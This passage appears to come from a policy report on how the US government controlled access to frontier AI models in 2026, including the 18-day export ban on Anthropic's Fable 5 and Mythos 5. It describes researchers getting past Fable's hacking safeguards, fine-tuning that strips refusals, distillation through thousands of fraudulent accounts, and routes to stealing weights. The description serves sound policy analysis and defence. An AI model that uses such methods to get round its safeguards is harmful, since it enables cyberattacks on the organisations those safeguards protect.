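No antitrust complaint or official inquiry about Glasswing, Daybreak or Trusted Access for Cyber appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the legal criticism has come from scholars. In ProMarket's *Project Glasswing*, Madhavi Singh warns that the consortium could break antitrust law and calls for regulatory oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. Besanson had counted Google's and Microsoft's participation in Anthropic's favour, but Singh sees such an exclusive consortium as a risk in itself. Admitting more competitors would weaken a complaint about exclusion but give the members more opportunities to collude.

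The closest lawsuit concerns a different kind of cooperation, an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the agreement was illegal and that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

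## Government control over who may use frontier models

In 2025 a company that lost access to one developer's models could usually buy from another, and the government did not help decide who got access. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models and choosing their first users. Ten days later it used export law to bar all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The ban took both models offline worldwide for 18 days.

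### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme with three parts:

1. **A classified threshold.** Officials test models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main electronic intelligence agency, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
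2. **A voluntary review.** A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. **Joint selection.** The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials keep off the partner list cannot sue under it.

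One clause favours wider access by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had left out most organisations of this kind when it first chose partners for Mythos. But the clause does not oblige any developer to serve them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the scheme. Developers can decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The scheme would also collect sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems, making those systems a target.

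### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

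Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

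Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, but also develops competing models. Nolan (2026) explains in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Whatever Amazon's reasons, officials needed someone with no stake in the outcome to check its report.

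The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

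At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

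### What officials feared

The main stated concern was the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, so anything that removed the safeguards was alarming. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if a company keeps describing its product as a munition (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

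Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, before Anthropic added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecom company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

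The news outlet Semafor reported a third concern, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the method Amazon found. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

These concerns applied to different models. The way around safeguards mattered for Fable, because Mythos had already been released with fewer of them, while the partner list mattered only for Mythos. Officials could have asked for a fix to Fable and for particular partners to lose access to Mythos. Instead, one order cut off every foreign user's access to both models.

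### Anthropic's rebuttal

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that treating one narrow failure as grounds for a recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

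Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in its later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick.

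Anthropic ran those tests itself and had much to gain from the result, but the government published no assessment that contradicts it. If the result is right, the government could not answer the OECD secretariat's question of how the restriction materially reduces the risk, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same day.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official could be right even if Amazon's example was harmless. Officials may have feared that a small failure in Fable's safeguards would lead to a larger one, giving an attacker abilities no other public model had. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a method that broadly defeated its safeguards. The two sides mostly disagreed about how well a minor failure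 predicts a serious one, which neither could demonstrate quickly.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing that risk, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

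It is also doubtful that a model's answer to a user's question counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The bill to extend export controls to remote use of chips suggests that Congress also saw a gap in the law.

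The department's best argument is that access allows distillation and so may in effect release the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

The order went further than the Diffusion Rule, which did not restrict paid access through an API. If the Commerce Department's interpretation is correct, the department can decide which foreigners may use almost any American AI service.

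No court has ruled on that interpretation. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by 16 June. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible. Like China Telecom, Anthropic faced a condition it could not realistically meet.

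On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned before Fable, the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted safeguards. But Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait, even though Anthropic had vetted them too.

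Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests than before. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the order is harder to justify.

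*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Unlike the chip licences, this arrangement gave the Treasury no share of revenue, which makes the security explanation more credible. But Anthropic did promise the government a significant allocation of compute for testing and research.

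The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. It wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

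The limits lasted about two weeks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had lifted them. A White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI any clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The timing and scope of releases were up to the companies.

That is a correct reading of the executive order, but companies face a threat if they refuse, so the scheme is voluntary mainly in form. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that criticises the arrangement, points out that OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still offline, so OpenAI had reason to doubt that a refusal would be safe. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process (S&P Global,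 2026).

### Gold Eagle

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cybersecurity programmes. One source said that Gold Eagle would approve which companies could use new models.

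A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The denial does not fully address the report, because approving a release is different from approving a list of users. Quartz (2026) repeats CNBC's account without adding a source of its own.

The executive order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users. If CNBC is right, a body that Trump created to distribute repairs for flaws now also decides who gets the tools for finding them. The two jobs are somewhat related, because officials who know which systems are most exposed can judge who needs a model. But a company that reports to Gold Eagle would be disclosing its weaknesses to the same officials who control its access.

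### The unpublished review framework

Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline. On 4 August they presented it to a selected group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and said they did not plan to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public does not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune (2026).

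The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used it. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), officials from several agencies would take part, and it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models.

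That exemption protects small developers from an expensive process. As a security rule it is weaker, because cost is a poor guide to danger.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their argument that secrecy helps the largest laboratories, because officials had shown those laboratories the rules and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A developer that doesn't know the threshold for review can't plan a release around it, and may discover at launch that it needed a review. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

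Companies that wanted early access were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Without published criteria, an applicant left out cannot tell whether officials judged it unsafe or unimportant, or never considered it.

### How allied governments reacted

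The order of 12 June treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency, whereas chip controls had at least separated close allies from adversaries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

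In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. The presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call". Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building AI capacity.

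Europe would need years and a great deal of money to build a frontier model. Running an open-weight model on European computers would protect it from a shutdown sooner, because no government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported on Gold Eagle, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America slowed itself down. The order was meant to keep a capability from China, but it gave America's allies a reason to depend on Chinese models.

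### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when Lutnick's letter arrived. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. The label barred the armed forces from using the models, and contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

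Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies get around the label and adopt Anthropic's new models. Trump's suggestion that Huawei could be part of a trade deal had raised similar doubts about how seriously officials took their own warning. However, an agency might accept a known risk to get a tool it badly needs.

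Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court decided on 8 April that the Pentagon's label could stand during the litigation, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

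The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the government could have both faced a real risk and wanted to punish Anthropic. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On its own, this reason would also apply to most other developers of closed models, which also keep the weights and can change how their models behave. It applies to Anthropic in particular only if the company's demand for limits on military use shows that it would interfere.

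Some critics saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and Ball said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, but no public evidence establishes the motive.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

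China Telecom also lost access because of what a foreign government might do, but it received a much fuller process than Anthropic.

| | China Telecom's licence | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 19 months between the agencies' request and the decision | Less than a day; 90 minutes by Anthropic's account |
| **Criteria** | Detailed written reasons | None published, and no details of the threat in the letter |
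| **Evidence** | Public findings, plus secret material | A spoken description, and no published assessment |
| **Scope** | One carrier's American services | Every foreign national and every use |
| **Duration** | Indefinite | No end date; 18 days in practice |
| **Appeal** | A court reviewed and upheld the decision | No ruling; the customer's suit ended when access returned |

Four members of Congress, two from each party, noticed most of these gaps at the time. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they asked Lutnick what tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same capability, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires for emerging technologies.

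Kessler partly addressed this in July, when he testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. He declined to confirm or deny the report about Jassy, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Publishing even a summary of what CAISI had concluded by 12 June would show whether the evaluation came before the decision.

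The ban's scope is harder to defend than its speed. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries and uses, and Anthropic already barred customers in China. The filter that ended the episode targeted one method and was a milder remedy than a worldwide ban. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to install it by a deadline and imposed the ban only if the company failed to comply.

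### The case for acting quickly and in secret

Governments sometimes have to act before they have proof, because a developer can restore a service that it switched off by mistake but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or a bank. Anthropic had treated Amazon's finding as minor, and an outsider could not tell in a few hours whether that was right. A public hearing might also have taught attackers how to get round the safeguards.

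A calculation with made-up numbers shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that a serious failure in Fable's safeguards would cause $500 million of harm a day, and that users lose $10 million a day while the model is offline. Switching it off is worthwhile if the probability of a serious failure is above 2%. An official who estimated the probability at 5% on 12 June would have been right to switch the model off, since the expected harm was $25 million a day. If two days of testing then lowered the estimate to 1%, the expected harm would fall to $5 million a day. Each further day offline would cost society $5 million more than it saved, or $80 million over the remaining 16 days.

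The case for speed therefore supports a short suspension followed by a prompt review. Anthropic published its rebuttal on the first night and the experts' letter followed on 14 June, but no rule required officials to reconsider by a set date. An emergency order that expired after, say, seven days unless officials justified an extension would still have let them act quickly.

Some secrecy is also justified. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Publishing intelligence about a Chinese group may reveal its source. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long a review takes or how a refused company can object. A judge can also examine secret evidence in private, as the D.C. Circuit did in China Telecom's case.

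Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the surprise order could also make laboratories less open with the government, which relies on them for early news of dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to a government that withdraws a model without publishing any evidence.

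## Forms of model access and how far each spreads a capability

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because no customer had a copy. If Anthropic had licensed the weights to one company abroad, that company could have kept using the model regardless of what the Commerce Department wrote. A duty to provide access therefore has to specify the form of access as well as who qualifies.

### Six forms of access

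The forms below run from the easiest to contain after a mistake to the hardest.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider can see and stop | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised testing** | Run agreed tests, sometimes with safeguards off | Sees every request and can end the session | The test results and any attack code the tester kept |
| **Vetted use through an API** | Make sensitive requests that the public version blocks | Knows who is asking and can close one account | Misuse until the account closes, plus saved answers |
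| **General API use** | Make any request that passes the filters | Sees requests, but often not who is really behind them | Little from one account, more if thousands collect answers for distillation |
| **Fine-tuning on the provider's computers** | Train a private version on the user's own examples | Sees the examples and can delete the version | Misuse of a version with weaker safeguards until deletion |
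| **Weights held by a licensee** | Run, alter and retrain the model in private | Sees only what audits reveal, and can end the licence but not the copy | The whole capability, permanently |
| **Public weights** | Do all of that and pass copies on | Nothing | Nothing further, since everyone already has them |

This ranking does not measure how much harm one user could do. A vetted tester using a model without safeguards can do more damage than an anonymous customer whose hacking requests the filters block, but vetting limits the number of such testers and ensures their names are known.

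Some attackers also get access through general APIs. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A provider can close such accounts once it finds them, but some business contracts bar it from storing requests, which makes the accounts harder to find.

Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) can undo safeguards even when the provider keeps the weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. A provider can screen the examples, but ones that look harmless may also weaken a model's refusals.

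Licensees have already leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. The French developer Mistral shared a model with one of its early customers, and an employee of that customer leaked it in January 2024.

Once a model's weights are public, a licence is the only remaining control. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and products above set sizes to carry branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue but would not stop a criminal, who has no reason to obey a licence.

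### Why a developer can withdraw a service but not a copy

An API customer receives the model's answers but not its weights, so closing the account ends the access. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable computer without contacting the developer. A contract can require the holder to delete the weights, but nobody can verify that no other copy exists.

Safeguards are also easier to remove for anyone who holds the weights. Many filters are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's computers, so someone running the model elsewhere can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. A developer that discovers a new attack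 can add a filter to its own service overnight, but cannot add one to copies on other people's computers.

Developers moved towards controlled services before the practice had a name. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess each version, but eventually published the full weights. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that a developer has to limit what people can do with a dangerous system and stop them from escaping those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. He thought cloud services did both better than software on the user's own machine. Developers can limit use through vetting and filters, and the main threat to those limits is distillation.

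### Keeping the weights from thieves

Structured access works only while the developer keeps the weights secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal them and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
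3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Routine operations by leading state intelligence agencies
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states

RAND considered the fifth level out of reach at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend protections. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at the time, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls were meant to stop most criminal groups but not the most capable states, which puts them near RAND's third level.

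Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This works because the files are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Copying them would take about six hours at one gigabit a second but 26 days at ten megabits a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice a theft.

If developers had to license their weights, every licensee would need similar protection, because a thief could target the least secure holder. A regulator could make high security a condition of the licence, but that would shut out most small access seekers.

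### Distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell to China, so it believed the developers had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

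Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Some details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company launched the model it was training, and compared the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

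This evidence is specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic described the records without publishing them. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, too little to explain much of a frontier model's ability. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the findings, which it used to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

The US government took up the accusation in July, when the White House alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on sale for a total of only about 24 days by then. A large campaign could still collect millions of answers in that time, but Moonshot would have had to work quickly to use them in Kimi K3, which was already out.

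On 8 September the NSA, FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic separately named seven companies, but neither disclosure measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

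Price does little to deter distillation. If each of MiniMax's 13 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the bill would be $650,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Limits on individual accounts don't help much either, since 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, about what an ordinary customer might send.

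A service therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says it runs classifiers that recognise the requests distillers tend to send, and links accounts that act together. It also says it shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and checks applicants for educational, research and start-up accounts more strictly. It is working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures do not recover answers that a distiller has already saved.

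Distillation is a weaker reason to refuse vetted access than general access. An organisation in the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber programme can have at most 75 users, so each would have to send more than 170,000 requests to match the number MiniMax sent. A provider could also easily use distillation as a pretext, because a company that compares several models on the same thousands of questions sends repetitive traffic too. If a provider under an access duty cut off a rival for distilling, a regulator could ask for evidence of volume, repetition and coordination between accounts.

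Distillers can also copy only what a service shows them. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, although it beat other open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Fable's filters passed hacking requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic designed them to, Moonshot would have had few strong examples of hacking to learn from.

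### What a refusal withholds from attackers

Refusing access prevents only the harm that an attacker could not have done with other tools, which specialists call the marginal risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker has a 12% chance of causing $100 million of damage with a restricted model and a 10% chance with the best open-weight model. Refusal would reduce the expected harm by only $2 million, though the provider might cite the full $12 million. In the earlier model of wrong refusals, *p* should therefore be the difference between the two chances.

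The size of that difference depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a combined index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew because Kimi's score stayed the same while 29 days passed.

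Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. It had caught up in general ability with Fable 5, a closed model that the government had shut down in June after Amazon's warning. Amazon itself published Ergo's weights less than six months after the shutdown. Ergo's general score does not show that it can hack as well as Fable 5.

The lag in hacking is longer. In October, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which implies a lag of six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models scored 171. Some scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate is rough. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to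 ten months through most of 2025.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model scored 165 on Epoch's index, and no open-weight model had reached that score six months later. By this measure, the restriction did withhold something that attackers could not download, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that open-weight progress had made the debate over the restriction irrelevant. By October, however, closed models on general sale had passed Mythos Preview, so an attacker could instead try to get round their safeguards.

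Uren's argument is stronger for simpler attacks. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from that code. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Refusing to sell a company a stronger model would not prevent those attacks, and could make them harder to stop if that company helps others find and fix flaws.

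Open-weight developers can also try to make their downloadable models less dangerous. Moonshot found that Kimi's hacking ability had grown with general training because security material was mixed into the training data. It removed this material from two later stages of K3.1 Pro's training but kept the ordinary coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). To test the model, Moonshot gave it a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

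| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Moonshot built the new model on top of K3, so it could not take out what K3 had already learned. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on attack examples again. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports figures for two other models that suggest an even smaller effect on attackers, because they could download DeepSeek's stronger model instead.

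Moonshot said that an open release should not extend the limit of what hackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Here a developer is applying the marginal-risk argument to its own release. But if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes the baseline that justifies the next, and the capability available to everyone keeps rising even though no single release adds much.

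### A security firm asks for a restricted model

Suppose a firm with 30 professional testers wants a restricted cyber model to check its clients' systems. For illustration, assume that access is worth $500,000 to the firm and its clients, and that there is a 5% chance that criminals break into the firm soon after it gets access. The criminals would then do $200,000 of damage for each day that they have a capability they could not get elsewhere.

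| | Duty covers vetted API use | Duty covers the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **How long criminals keep the capability** | 3 days, until the provider closes the account | About 200 days, until an open-weight model catches up |
| **Harm if they break in** | $600,000 | $40 million |
| **Expected harm** | $30,000 | $2 million |
| **Benefit of access** | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Society should** | **serve** | **refuse** |

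The firm is equally trustworthy in both columns. If the access duty covers API use, a provider would need evidence that this firm is unusually dangerous before refusing it access. A regulator unsure whether the firm is dangerous could order a trial with a few users and full logging, and stop the trial if something went wrong, but could not do this with licensed weights.

If equal treatment gave copies to 20 similar firms, each with an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 64%.

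The weights might not be worth having. Just holding a model the size of Kimi K3 in memory at one byte per parameter would take about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, running them for a year would cost about $613,000, which is more than the whole benefit.

The firm has one good reason to prefer the weights. If it used an API, its clients' code and every flaw it found would pass through the computers of a provider that may sell a competing security product. A rule requiring API access would need to bar the provider's product teams from seeing those records, while still letting its security staff check them for misuse.

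The case for withholding the weights also weakens with time. When an open-weight model is 50 days from catching up, the expected harm from licensing the weights falls to $500,000, equal to the initial benefit. The firm also has less to gain by then, because it could soon download a similar model. A security exception for weights could therefore expire, or require new evidence, once open-weight models reach the restricted capability.

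### Evaluators' access under the EU AI Act

Outside evaluators ask for access to judge a model's dangers. They often need more access than a customer gets, because someone who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a skill or its safeguards are blocking it. They seldom need a copy of the weights, since even tests that examine a model's internal workings can run on the developer's computers.

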